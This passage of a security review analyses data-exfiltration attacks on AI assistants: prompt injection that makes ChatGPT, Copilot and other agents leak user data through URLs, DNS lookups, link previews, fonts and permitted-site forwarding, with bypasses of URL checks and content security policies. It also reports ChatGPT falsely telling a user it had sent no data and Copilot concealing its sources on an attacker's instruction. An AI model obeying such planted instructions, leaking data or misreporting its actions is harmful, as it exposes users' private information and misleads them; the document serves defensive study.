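Taken literally, the guarantee also does not cover the method that ZombieAgent used. When the model picks one public address from a set, the address contains no user data, so the check has worked as intended, but the site's owner still learns something from the choice.

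OpenAI acknowledges this in the technical paper that accompanies the post, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. According to Embrace The Red, the paper points out that an attacker can still use a separate address for each letter, as Rehberger described in 2023. The addresses would have to be in OpenAI's index, but he notes that anyone with a fairly large website or blog probably already has 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit. An attacker could also assign meanings to thousands of pages.

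Rehberger mentions a further exception. As he understands it, ChatGPT treats an address the user enters directly in a message as safe for the rest of the chat. Some such exception is hard to avoid, because people expect an assistant to open a link they have just given it. But users also paste in long texts they haven't read closely. If the exception extends to every link in a pasted text, an attacker's links there don't need to be in the index.

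### How much a choice of links can carry

Residual leakage is the amount of data that can still get out after a control is in place. For a choice among fixed addresses, it has a calculable upper limit, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question. A choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits, because identifying the option takes that many yes-or-no questions.

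With ZombieAgent's 37 addresses, each request carries at most log₂ 37, or about 5.2 bits. If the model can reuse addresses and the attacker can see the order of the requests, k requests to a set of N addresses can form Nᵏ different sequences and carry k × log₂ N bits. Ten requests can then carry up to about 52 bits, and only the number of requests limits the total.

A model that can write its own addresses can send far more data per request. If an address has room for 2,000 characters of data and each character can be any of 64 symbols, each character carries 6 bits, so one request carries 12,000 bits, or about 1,500 bytes. That is roughly 250 words of plain English text. Sending the same amount through 37 fixed addresses would take about 2,300 requests.

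The name and address of the made-up employee in ShadowLeak totaled about forty characters, and the attack sent them in one request. Under the exact-link rule, sending the same details would take about forty requests, one per character. The rule made the attack slower and easier to detect, but an agent working in the cloud can still open forty pages.

If the model can open each address only once but the attacker still sees the order, there are about e × N! possible ordered selections from N addresses, where e is about 2.718 and N! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to N. For 37 addresses, this comes to about 145 bits per session. If the attacker also can't see the order, they learn only which addresses the model opened. Each address is either opened or not, so there are 2ᴺ possible combinations, which carry at most N bits.

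| What the model can do | Upper limit on the leak | With 37 addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Write up to 2,000 characters into an address | 6 bits per character | Doesn't depend on a list; 12,000 bits per request |
| Choose among N addresses, with repeats and in order | log₂ N bits per request | 5.2 bits per request |
| Open each address once, in order | About log₂(e × N!) bits per session | 145 bits per session |
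| Open each address once, order lost | N bits per session | 37 bits per session |

These are upper limits, and a real attack will usually send less, because the model has to follow the attacker's code without mistakes and a simple code wastes much of the capacity. ZombieAgent's 370 numbered addresses could in principle carry 370 bits in one session, even if no address is repeated and the order is unreliable, but Radware used them to send a block of ten characters, about 52 bits.

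Even 37 bits is enough for some sensitive facts. A date of birth within the last century takes about 15 bits, a six-digit login code takes 20, and a ten-digit phone number takes 33. A secret key of forty random digits and upper- and lower-case letters takes about 238. So a tight limit would protect the keys that Zenity stole from a user's Drive much better than it would protect a diagnosis or a login code.

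With 4,096 indexed pages, each request carries 12 bits instead of 5.2, so about 110 times as many pages let an attacker send data only slightly more than twice as fast. But if each page can be visited only once, the most an attacker can send in a session grows in proportion to the number of pages. Even when the order of visits is lost, that limit rises from 37 bits to 4,096 bits, which is enough for a short paragraph.

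### Caching and a ban on repeat visits

Rehberger proposed two ways to make ChatGPT's remaining leak harder to use: caching each page for a few minutes, so that a second request for the same address doesn't reach the site, or preventing the agent from visiting the same full address more than once in a session. Both would block the repeat visits an attacker needs to spell out words with one address per letter. He acknowledged that some data would still get out, and he hadn't tested whether OpenAI already did either.

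Caching is the weaker of the two if the copies expire quickly, because the model can wait and use the same address again. A ban on repeats lasts for the whole session, but an attacker with many pages can get around it by giving each character several addresses, as ZombieAgent already did to mark positions. Forty characters would need 40 × 37 = 1,480 addresses, all of which would have to be in the crawler's index to pass the public-index check. That is a lot of pages to prepare for one attack, although an established site might have them already.

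Planted memories weaken both proposals further. If the ban resets with every chat, an instruction that runs in every chat can leak the same amount again each time, so ten chats could leak ten times as much as one. The memory rule therefore affects how much data can leak, even though it has nothing to do with addresses.

Limiting the number of pages an agent can open also limits how much data can leak. If the model opens exactly ten different addresses out of 4,096 and the order is lost, the choice can carry about 98 bits, compared with 4,096 bits without a limit. Schwartzman ran into such a limit in 2024, when ChatGPT opened at most ten addresses per prompt. Deep Research can't work under such a low limit because its purpose is to read many pages. A limit per site might be more practical, because a legitimate research task seldom needs hundreds of near-identical pages from one unfamiliar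 domain. However, an attacker could spread the pages over several domains.

The one-visit limit also depends on N being a fixed number. Anthropic's rule for Claude had no fixed N, because every page Claude fetched could offer more links. Willison (2026) reports that in Ayush Paul's attack, Claude followed a path through such links that spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. The server showed the trap only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the site wouldn't have seen it. Anthropic paid no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally.

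A ban on repeat visits wouldn't have stopped this, because a path through newly generated pages never needs to use an address twice. The public-index check would be a much better defence, because covering every possible six-letter path would take 26⁶ pages (about 309 million), and the crawler would need to have recorded all of them before the attack. The check therefore removes the most efficient ways to leak data through the choice of which page to visit, but the small fixed set of pages that Rehberger describes still works.

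For users who can't accept even that, OpenAI offers Lockdown Mode, which reached personal accounts in June 2026 and removes some features. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said it wasn't meant for everyone and recommended it to people whose work or data puts them at higher risk. Willison (2026) welcomed the mode because its restrictions don't rely on a model's judgement. He also inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a determined attacker, which fits OpenAI's concession in its paper about the use of one address per letter.

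## Ways out that the patched checks did not cover

The limits on residual leakage apply only to requests that a check examines. An assistant usually has several exfiltration channels, and developers add more whenever they ship a new app or tool. In most of the cases below, the control worked on the channel it guarded, but the data left through another.

### Apps that never received the check

At first url_safe protected only ChatGPT's web app. On the day the check appeared, Rehberger found that the iOS app lacked it, and he expected that the Android app did too. On Embrace The Red he suggested that OpenAI run such checks on its servers instead.

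The macOS and Android apps that shipped in 2024 had the same gap, and ChatGPT's new memory feature made it much more serious. According to the timeline on Embrace The Red, Rehberger reported in May 2024 that a web page could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the ticket as a model safety issue rather than a security one. In June he sent a demonstration of SpAIware, an attack that used a planted memory to leak every later chat. His planted text stopped working in July, but he soon found a version that worked.

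The macOS fix came that September in version 1.2024.247, about three months after the demonstration and nine months after the web app received the check.

Other vendors have had similar gaps. In December 2024, Rehberger announced that Anthropic had fixed a data leak in Claude's iOS app (quoted in Willison, 2024). He added that leaks through images often exist in mobile apps too.

### Code environments without internet access

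ChatGPT can write and run Python code to analyse a user's files. The code runs in a container, an isolated Linux system that OpenAI blocks from connecting to the internet. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) confirms that direct connections failed. But the container could look up domain names, and those lookups reached servers outside it.

Before a program can contact a website, it has to look up the numerical address for the site's name through the Domain Name System (DNS). A server called a resolver receives the query and, if it doesn't have the answer, forwards the query to the server responsible for that domain. The query includes the full name with any subdomain, so an attacker who owns the domain can read user data placed in the subdomain. The container never contacts the attacker directly, because the resolver forwards the query.

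A DNS lookup can carry much more data than a choice among fixed links. A full domain name can have up to 253 characters. If about 200 of them carry data, and each can be any of 36 letters and digits, one lookup carries roughly 1,000 bits, compared with 5.2 bits for a choice among ZombieAgent's 37 addresses.

The attacker's server can also put data in its reply. Check Point used this to control the system remotely, sending commands into the container and receiving the results. The results went straight to the attacker's server without appearing in the conversation, so ChatGPT's safety checks on its answers didn't apply to them.

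ChatGPT normally asks permission before a custom GPT sends data to an outside service, showing the destination and the data, but it didn't ask here. According to Check Point, the model treated the container as unable to send anything out, so it didn't identify the lookups as a transfer. Training a model to refuse leaks doesn't help much with a channel that the model treats as closed. In one demonstration, a GPT posing as a personal doctor read a patient's laboratory results and sent the patient's name and its medical assessment to the researchers' server. When asked whether it had sent the data anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not.

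The attack required the victim to paste a malicious prompt into the chat or open a malicious GPT. Check Point suggests that attackers could advertise such a prompt as a productivity trick or a free way to unlock paid features.

OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem, and it finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026. Check Point doesn't say when it reported the flaw or what OpenAI changed, so we can't calculate how long the channel stayed open. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone exploited it maliciously. OpenAI had published the public-index check three weeks before the fix, but that check applies only to web addresses that ChatGPT is about to fetch, and a name lookup doesn't fetch one.

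Microsoft 365 Copilot also runs code in an isolated environment, and researchers at Rubrik Zero Labs, part of a data security company, got data out by escaping from it. *Phantom Keystrokes* (Fiehler, 2026) describes the attack, called ChatMate, which the researchers presented at the Black Hat USA conference that August. Hidden text in a Word document led the assistant to run the attacker's code, and a flaw in the surrounding cloud infrastructure let that code escape to the underlying server. Unlike the isolated environment, the server had internet access, so the attacker could send prompts into the victim's live session and read the answers.

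Fiehler doesn't name the product, but he writes that the flaws were fixed before they were publicly disclosed. SiliconANGLE's *AI sandbox escape exposes gaps in enterprise assistant security* (2026), from an interview segment that Rubrik sponsored, identifies the product as Microsoft 365 Copilot and reports that Microsoft patched the vulnerability. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-47061* (2026), a vulnerability database entry dated 5 June, is better evidence. It reproduces the researcher's own announcement, which gives the flaw's public catalogue number, CVE-2026-32193, and mentions a $48,000 bounty from Microsoft. None of the three gives the date of the original report.

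ChatMate is only partly a case of an unguarded exit. The block on internet access held as long as the code stayed isolated, so the attacker had to break the isolation. Check Point's researchers used the lookup channel and never had to leave the container. Closing that channel would not have stopped ChatMate, although limiting the server's own outgoing connections might have.

### Links that a messaging app opens

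People increasingly use AI agents through messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram. When a message contains a link, these apps usually fetch the page to show its title and a thumbnail, called a link preview. If planted text makes an agent write a link with private data in the address, the app sends that data to the attacker's server as soon as the message arrives, even if the user never clicks the link.

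The agent never opens the address, so a control on the agent's own web requests doesn't stop the leak. A check in the vendor's chat app doesn't help because the user reads the message outside that app. Since the model writes the whole address, this channel can carry as much data as the original image leak.

Rehberger had described the risk of link previews in Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, which Willison (2024) covered on 21 August 2024. According to its documentation, Slack previewed all links by default, including those posted by apps. Developers could turn previews off for an app's messages, but had to know that this was necessary.

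In 2026 the security company PromptArmor reported in *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* that the problem had spread to agents. It found that OpenClaw, a popular agent, was exposed in its default Telegram configuration. It also ran a public page where people could check whether their own combination of agent and app leaked data through link previews. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* lists Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio, a Microsoft tool for building agents, among the affected platforms. Rehberger found the same weakness in an Anthropic connector that lets assistants post to Slack. He rated it 7.5, or high severity, in Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* and recommended disabling previews in the connector's messages.

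PromptArmor's fix for OpenClaw is also a setting, which each user has to change. With link previews off, PromptArmor's test page received no data. The company wants messaging apps to offer preview controls for individual chats, and agent developers to use them or pass the choice on to users. That division of responsibility is sensible, but every new agent stays exposed until someone changes a default. Previews were fairly harmless when people wrote the links, so neither the app nor the agent looks faulty when tested alone.

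PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a related weakness in Cowork, an agent that carries out tasks across a user's Microsoft 365 account. Willison (2026) wrote about it on 26 May. Cowork needs the user's approval to message other people, but not to message the user. However, the user's mail or chat program may load outside content when it displays a message, so even a message sent only to the user can cause the program to contact an outside server.

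The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials, and the same injection also worked with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. With only five trials, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as about 55%, but even that would be a serious weakness in an agent that can run scheduled tasks unattended. PromptArmor calls this a design risk rather than a specific bug and reports no fix. Users can't remove the exemption, so PromptArmor mainly advises restricting which files users, and therefore the agent, can reach.

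### Browser navigation in consumer Copilot

In 2023, Microsoft fixed the image leak in Bing Chat, the forerunner of its consumer Copilot. In late 2025, it gave the Copilot in its Edge browser a tool for opening web pages. Restrictions on the images a chat page may load don't apply when the browser itself moves to another page, so the tool created a new way for data to leak.

In a test he describes on Embrace The Red, Rehberger hid instructions in an uploaded file. Copilot gathered the facts it had stored about the user and opened a page on Rehberger's server with those facts in the address. The instructions took effect only when the user sent another reply. Rehberger isn't sure whether an attacker could also have planted them in Copilot's memory to repeat the leak in later chats, because Microsoft may have fixed the memory flaw before it added the navigation tool. Microsoft reported that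 fix on 6 December 2025.

Rehberger disclosed his Copilot findings to Microsoft in 2025. When he tried the navigation attack again a few weeks before his 2026 conference talk, Copilot consistently blocked the file, and Microsoft said it could no longer reproduce the attack. He concluded that Microsoft had probably added guardrails and filters for incoming content. He didn't think Copilot had yet adopted anything like the public-index check, which OpenAI and Google both use in some form.

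If he is right, Microsoft made the injection harder but left the way out open. Planted text that gets past the filter could still trigger the navigation tool, so the fix only stops the known attack. Closing the channel itself would require limiting which addresses the tool may open.

### Controls in the prompt and controls on the network

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compared defences that instruct the model to behave safely with defences that inspect its requests. The test agent used qwen2.5:7b, a small open model that can run locally, and had a tool for making web requests. Its context, the text the model can see, contained a made-up secret key. In every run, the user asked the agent to summarise a page, and the software automatically added the page's title, description and text to the context.

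The researchers hid instructions in one of four places on the page and had the agent reach it either directly or through a redirect. The instructions told the agent to send the key either whole or in four pieces. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs.

The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 runs (88.1%). In 95% of those runs, the answer shown to the user looked harmless, so checking only the agent's answers would have missed nearly all the leaks. The agent did not contact the server in any of 120 further runs with harmless pages.

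Splitting the key made the attack less reliable but harder to spot. In the figures for each combination, the agent contacted the server in about 99% of runs when told to send the whole key and 77% when told to split it. The share of runs in which the first request contained sensitive data fell from 96.7% to 26.3%. The paper reports a lower share, 15.8%, for the first three requests together, which can't be right under its own definition because a leak in the first request also counts as a leak in the first three.

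The researchers then tested defences against the simplest version of the attack, with the instructions in the page's text and the key sent whole. Each defence had 30 runs:

| Defence | Agent tried to contact the attacker | Request got through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and tags together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
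| Allowlist of four domains | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious-looking addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |

The agent obeyed the planted text every time, but the allowlist, enforced by ordinary code, blocked every request. The warnings lowered the attack's success rate, but not nearly to zero. Results for the warning alone and the warning with tags differed by three runs out of thirty, which could easily be chance.

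The evidence for the filters is weaker. The rules listed for the address filter block numerical addresses, certain domain endings and paths containing words such as "collect" or "steal". The paper calls this "redirect detection", but the rules don't follow redirects. The paper's sample requests have "collect" in the path, but a real attacker would choose another word.

The figures for the two text filters are also hard to explain. Both filters inspect a request after the model has written it, so they shouldn't have changed how often the agent tried to send one. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking text while the monitor was running, but they don't say how it would have known about the monitor. By my calculation from the paper's definition, the example key in the paper isn't random enough to trigger that filter.

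The key scores about 3.8 on the filter's measure, below the threshold of 4.0, so the filter would miss it. The filter also ignores values of ten characters or fewer, so it would miss a key split into pieces that short.

Lan and colleagues chose an attacker domain that was clearly outside the allowlist, so the perfect score is little evidence about harder cases. They acknowledge that attackers could use compromised sites or open redirects on permitted domains, much as Tenable did with Bing.

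The percentages for the warnings and tags apply only to one small model in a setup that favoured the attacker, with a minimal system prompt and the secret in plain view. Lan and colleagues argue that larger models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably, but they didn't test any. The Trajectory Labs test of Claude suggests the opposite, though PromptArmor's five successes against Cowork show that a newer model can still fail. The allowlist result depends much less on the model, because the code blocks requests to forbidden domains whichever model wrote them.

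This defense depends on every request passing through that code. The test agent could send data out only through its web request tool, and the researchers didn't try DNS lookups. ChatGPT's container could make them, and an agent on Telegram can leak data through a link preview without making a web request itself.

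## Microsoft Copilot: one rendering route closed, another found

A browser handles every request a page makes, so it is a good place to enforce an allowlist. Since 2023, Microsoft has relied on each page's Content Security Policy (CSP), which lists the sites the page may load from, to contain its assistants. It also removes external links and images from Copilot's answers.

Researchers have repeatedly got data past both controls. In all the attacks below, the data left because of something Copilot displayed on the user's screen.

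### Bing Chat's image policy

Bing Chat could read the web page the user had open. On 8 April 2023 Rehberger reported to Microsoft that a comment or an advertisement on that page could make the assistant find a password elsewhere on the page and send it out in an image URL. In his demonstration the planted text waited two turns before leaking anything, so the user had little reason to connect the leak with the page.

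Microsoft told Rehberger on 15 June that it had fixed the flaw, and when he reran his tests, the attack no longer worked. On Embrace The Red, he attributed this at least partly to a new Content Security Policy that let the page load images from only four bing.com addresses, which Bing Chat needed for tasks such as displaying images it had generated. Microsoft also seemed to have blocklisted his test domain, which wouldn't have stopped an attacker using a different one.

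The policy was a much better fix than the blocklist because it blocked every site Microsoft hadn't permitted, however the attacker worded the instructions. But a CSP checks only where a request is going. It can name a whole site or a folder on a site, and it ignores any parameters at the end of the address, so the model can still attach private data to an address on a permitted site. Microsoft was therefore relying on its own sites not to pass that data on.

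### Links with invisible text

In early 2024 Rehberger found a way to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot with an ordinary link. The list of permitted image sites doesn't apply to links the user clicks.

Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes an attack in which a planted email or shared document made Copilot search the user's other mail, for instance for login codes sent by Slack, and hide what it found inside a link. Copilot wrote the hidden text in Unicode tag characters, which mirror ordinary letters but which most web applications don't display. The link looked short and harmless, but clicking it sent the hidden email text to the attacker's server. Rehberger's planted email included an example of the encoding so that Copilot would get it right.

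On 17 January 2024 he reported only that Copilot could produce the invisible characters, and Microsoft closed the ticket the next day as low severity. He replied that the trick would matter more as part of a longer attack. On 10 February he sent the full attack chain, which stole sales figures, and three days later Microsoft opened a case. In April Microsoft asked for time until the end of May, and in mid-May it was still working on a comprehensive fix. By 2 July his attack no longer worked.

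The researcher asked Microsoft what it had changed so that other companies could learn from the fix, but Microsoft never told him. He had recommended that Copilot ignore the invisible characters, stop displaying clickable links, and not run searches in response to instructions in a document. From the outside, he could see that Copilot no longer displayed links. If that was the fix, Microsoft chose well, because the invisible characters only disguised the data, and a link could have carried it without them.

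### EchoLeak: another way to write a link

About six months later, in January 2025, Aim Labs, then the research arm of the security company Aim Security and now part of Cato Networks, found that Copilot still displayed some links. Ravia (2025) gives the lab's account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study from George Washington University, analyses the attack from published material. Reddy and Gujral had no part in discovering the attack and didn't reproduce it.

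The attacker sends an ordinary-looking email from outside the company, and the victim doesn't need to open it. Later the victim asks Copilot a work question. Copilot searches the mailbox and company files for related text, finds the email, and reads it alongside internal documents.

Aim made this more likely by writing a long email with sections on subjects employees often ask about, such as onboarding and leave, and repeating the same instructions in each. If Copilot splits long messages into pieces and retrieves the ones closest in meaning to the question, each section gives the attacker another chance. Ravia didn't know how Copilot's search worked, but in Aim's tests the email turned up for questions on various topics.

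Four controls should then have stopped or exposed the attack:

- **A classifier** looked for injected instructions in incoming text. Aim worded the email as though it were addressed to the employee and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let it through.
- **Link removal** deleted links and images that pointed outside the company from Copilot's answers. It recognised the usual Markdown form, in which the address comes right after the link's text. Markdown also has a reference form, in which the text carries a label and the address sits on a line of its own. Copilot's filter missed it.
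- **The CSP** stopped the browser from loading an image from Aim's server.
- **Source references** would have shown the user that Copilot had drawn on the email. The email asked its reader not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot complied.

Without a way around the CSP, Aim's attack worked only if the user clicked a link. To make it automatic, the researchers went through the sites from which Copilot's page could load images. The list, which Ravia published, has 29 distinct entries. Fourteen appear twice, and 11 allow any subdomain. The entries include storage accounts on Microsoft's separate clouds for China and the US government. Several teams seem to have added to the list over the years.

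According to Ravia, a redirect from a permitted site wouldn't have worked, because the browser wouldn't follow one when loading an image. Aim needed a permitted service that would fetch an outside address itself. SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, had one, but the victim would have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. Microsoft Teams, the chat application, had another that required no action from the victim.

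Copilot wrote an image address on the Teams site that contained the attacker's address and the stolen data. The browser allowed the request because Teams was on the list of allowed sites. Teams then contacted the attacker's server.

This is server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a trusted server to make a request on their behalf. The browser enforced the content security policy correctly throughout, but that policy doesn't control what Microsoft's servers do next. Microsoft had assumed that a request to one of its own sites would end there.

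#### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft finished the fix in May 2025, about four months after the report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Reddy and Gujral's timeline also lists some initial work in April. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Customers did not have to install anything, and Ravia believes no setting available to them could have prevented the attack.

Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips reference-style links and embedded images from incoming outside content. They also mention reports of new options to restrict Copilot's outside communication in some situations. Both descriptions are second-hand, and neither indicates whether Microsoft closed the Teams service to this use. Stripping links and images alone would be a weak fix, because the model can write such a link without a finished one to copy. In 2023, for example, Rehberger had Bing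 Chat assemble its image address piece by piece.

In their table of possible defences, Reddy and Gujral mark a strict CSP as sufficient to stop the automatic leak. They say the marks reflect "our tests", but elsewhere say they ran no experiments, so the table is best read as reasoning rather than test results. They advise allowing only those of the company's own sites that the application needs, with no wildcards. Teams is Microsoft's own site, so this advice would have helped only if Microsoft had decided that Copilot didn't need access to it.

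#### How serious it was

Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both records describe a flaw that an attacker can exploit remotely, without an account or any action by the victim. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral write more cautiously that there was no evidence of exploitation.

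Goldman (2025) in Fortune called EchoLeak the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. Whether it was depends on the definition, since Bing Chat's image leak didn't need a click either. Ravia claims more narrowly that earlier attacks either required the user to point the assistant at a malicious source or limited what could leak. EchoLeak avoids the first condition because Copilot finds the malicious email by itself. Reddy and Gujral say that before EchoLeak people largely regarded such attacks as theoretical, with no confirmed breaches. But EchoLeak had no confirmed breaches either, and researchers had already been demonstrating leaks on live products for two years.

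Ravia thinks the most telling part of the attack was that an email from outside the company contained a request for information that wasn't in the email. He calls this an LLM scope violation and compares it to an unprivileged program borrowing the access of a privileged one. None of Copilot's four controls checked for such violations. A control that did would address the cause more directly than any filter on links, although Aim was developing such a product and so had a reason to argue for one.

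### A login button inside a diagram

By August 2025 the researcher Adam Logue had found that links could also appear in the diagrams Copilot drew with Mermaid, a tool that turns short text descriptions into flowcharts and other figures. Mermaid diagrams can be styled to look like almost anything.

Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* describes an attack that began when a user asked Copilot to summarise Logue's spreadsheet. Hidden white text across several sheets gradually changed the task. Copilot fetched the user's recent emails and converted them into hexadecimal. It then split the result into short lines to fit Mermaid's line-length limit and drew a diagram that looked like a login button with a padlock. The user, believing they had to log in to see the document, clicked the button, which sent the emails to Logue's server.

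Copilot's link removal presumably checked the text of the answer, while Mermaid created the button's link separately. The user had to click the button, which makes the attack less serious than EchoLeak. An earlier, related flaw in Cursor, an AI code editor, needed no click because Cursor's diagrams could load images from other sites.

Logue reported the full attack on 15 August, after talking to Microsoft's security staff at the DEF CON conference. Microsoft had trouble reproducing it, so he sent videos, and the company confirmed it on 8 September. Microsoft fixed it on 26 September, 42 days after the report, by removing clickable links from Copilot's diagrams. A daily.dev summary of Logue's post describes the change a little more broadly, as ending interaction with dynamic content in diagrams. Either way, Microsoft removed the feature that the attack depended on, so rewording the instructions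 doesn't make the attack work again.

Logue received no bounty because Microsoft 365 Copilot was outside the programme's scope at the time. He drew on TaskTracker, Microsoft's research into detecting when a model drifts from its assigned task, to develop his planted text.

### A preview panel that loaded fonts

The next report came on 16 October 2025, less than three weeks after the diagram fix. Rehberger had noticed a newly added feature that let Copilot write a web page and display it inside the chat. The developers had anticipated the obvious attack, so the preview removed image tags before displaying the page.

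Web pages can load outside resources without using image tags. Rehberger asked Copilot to write a page that loaded them in as many ways as possible, and the filter missed one. The page's style sheet, which sets its colours and layout, specified a background image, and the preview tried to load it.

This got the request past the filter, but the CSP still blocked images from Rehberger's server. Instead of looking for a usable site on the long list of permitted ones, as Aim had, he used a font, which was easier. A CSP has a separate list for each kind of resource, and Copilot's list for fonts was even more permissive than its list for images. A style sheet told the browser to download a font from Rehberger's server, at an address that contained the stolen data, and the CSP allowed the request.

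By default, the preview opened on the page's code, and the browser loaded nothing until the view switched to the displayed page. In his planted text, Rehberger also asked Copilot to show the preview, and Copilot reliably switched the view itself. The default didn't protect the user because the model could override it and was already following the attacker's instructions.

On Embrace The Red he shows the complete attack in the desktop and web versions of Word, and in Excel on the web. In one case the user opens a shared document and only greets Copilot. Copilot then searches the mailbox for an email containing a code, writes a page with the email's contents in a font URL, and displays the page.

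The patch used a blocklist that removed image tags, but HTML has many other ways to load external content, including fonts. A filter that kept only harmless elements, such as headings and plain text, would have removed fonts even if its designers hadn't anticipated them.

Microsoft reproduced the flaw, catalogued as CVE-2026-24299, on 12 November. On 19 November, Rehberger sent a more serious version, in which an instruction planted in Copilot's memory leaked any password the user mentioned in later chats. Microsoft reported the memory part fixed on 6 December, but the font route stayed open for three more months, and a malicious document could still use it within a single chat. Microsoft began rolling out the fix for the original flaw on 25 February 2026 and marked the case resolved on 5 March, 140 days after the first report.

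### Why the policy differed between applications

Four days after his first report, Rehberger realised that the CSP differed depending on whether he used Copilot on its own chat page, in SharePoint or in Excel on the web.

A browser applies the CSP of the page it is displaying, regardless of which component wrote the text. Microsoft builds Copilot into many applications, each with its own list of permitted sites. Excel's developers may have good reasons to permit a site that Copilot's developers would never have chosen, and Copilot's output in Excel can then load resources from that site too. As a result, an image that one application blocks can load in another, even when the model and its answer are identical.

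Rehberger had little confidence in the lists, which included test and pre-production systems alongside live ones, and some entries with what looked like individual employees' user names. He also pointed to azureedge.net, a Microsoft hosting domain where customers control many subdomains. He concluded that a CSP isn't a reliable security boundary in Copilot. The font attack supports his conclusion, although a tight policy applied to both fonts and images in every application would have stopped it.

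Kokatsu's 2024 slides, *Piloting Edge Copilot*, describe a firmer arrangement in Microsoft's Edge browser. Copilot ran in a frame, a page embedded within another page. The frame had its own strict policy, and the surrounding page also required it to meet a minimum policy. A frame loaded from its own server can keep the same rules wherever a developer embeds it. The Microsoft 365 versions that Rehberger tested evidently didn't protect Copilot this uniformly.

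He expects the same problem at any company that sells an AI component for customers to embed in their own sites. If the component relies on the surrounding page to block leaks, the vendor has to tell customers so and say which rules to set. Microsoft owned both the component and the page, and the protection still failed.

### SearchLeak: cleaning the answer too late

*SearchLeak*, which the security company Varonis published on 15 June 2026, describes an attack that used images, a route Microsoft had been blocking since Bing Chat. The attack targeted Copilot's search page for business customers, which finds information in email, calendars and company files. The attacker put instructions in a link to Microsoft's own site, a technique Varonis had already used against the consumer Copilot in an attack called Reprompt. Once the victim clicked the link, Copilot looked up an email and wrote its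 title into an image address.

Copilot had a sensible way to neutralise such an image. It wrapped the answer in a code block, which makes the browser show the markup as plain text instead of acting on it. But Copilot applied the wrapping only when it had finished writing, and the browser had been drawing the answer as it arrived:

1. Copilot starts sending its answer, which includes an image tag.
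2. The browser reads the tag and immediately requests the image.
3. Copilot finishes, and its software wraps the answer in a code block.
4. The user sees harmless text, but the request has already left.

Programmers call this a race condition because the outcome depends on which of two things happens first. ChatGPT's url_safe avoided the problem by checking each image address before the client loaded it. Varonis likewise recommends cleaning the output just before the browser draws it.

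The CSP should still have blocked the request, since the attacker's site wasn't on the list, but it allowed requests to Bing. Bing's image search accepts the address of a picture and fetches the picture from Bing's own servers to analyse it. Varonis had Copilot write a Bing address that contained the attacker's address, which in turn contained the email's title. The CSP allowed the browser to contact Bing, and Bing's servers then requested the attacker's address, which sent the title to the attacker.

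EchoLeak had used a Teams service in the same way. Ravia's list, which Aim made public a year before Varonis published, already permitted every subdomain of bing.com. Microsoft's 2023 image policy for Bing Chat, a different product, also permitted Bing's main site. Microsoft says it looks for variants when someone reports a flaw. Here the natural variant was any other permitted service that fetches an address supplied by a stranger, and Microsoft either didn't look for one or missed Bing's.

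Varonis says each part of its chain was manageable on its own and the attack needed all of them. That seems right. If the wrapping had come earlier, the browser would never have requested the image, and if the CSP had blocked Bing's image search, the request would have failed. A CSP can allow one folder of a site and block others, so Microsoft might have been able to block the search service and still allow Bing's pictures.

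In the demonstration, Copilot leaked only the subject line of an email. Many services put login codes in subject lines, so one can be enough to help someone break into an account. Varonis says the same method could reach anything the user can find through Copilot, including meeting notes and files.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* reports a score of 10 out of 10, while Varonis mentions only the highest severity label. TechRadar also reports that Microsoft patched the flaw earlier in June. Varonis doesn't say when it reported the flaw. It also doesn't say how Microsoft fixed it, so it's unclear whether Microsoft changed the timing of the wrapping, the treatment of Bing, or both.

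#### The same weakness in other products

Other companies have made the same mistake with CSPs. Willison wrote in January 2026 about Superhuman, an email app whose assistant could load images from docs.google.com. Google Forms runs on that domain and stores data sent in a request's URL, so an attacker only had to create a form. Text planted in one email made the assistant send the contents of dozens of others, including legal and medical messages, to the form. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw.

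In this case Google stored the data where the form's owner could read it, rather than forwarding it to the attacker. Azure Blob Storage had done much the same when Rehberger bypassed url_safe. An attacker can therefore get around a CSP through a permitted site that either forwards requests or lets a customer read them. Anyone reviewing a list of permitted sites has to check for both, across what may be hundreds of services on a large site.

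GitHub Copilot Chat's block on images from untrusted domains also failed. Omer Mayraz of Legit Security later combined prompt injection with a way around the chatbot's content security policy to extract access keys for Amazon's cloud and details of unpublished security flaws, according to SC Media's *Private repository info exposed by GitHub Copilot Chat vulnerability*.

### Which findings were bypasses

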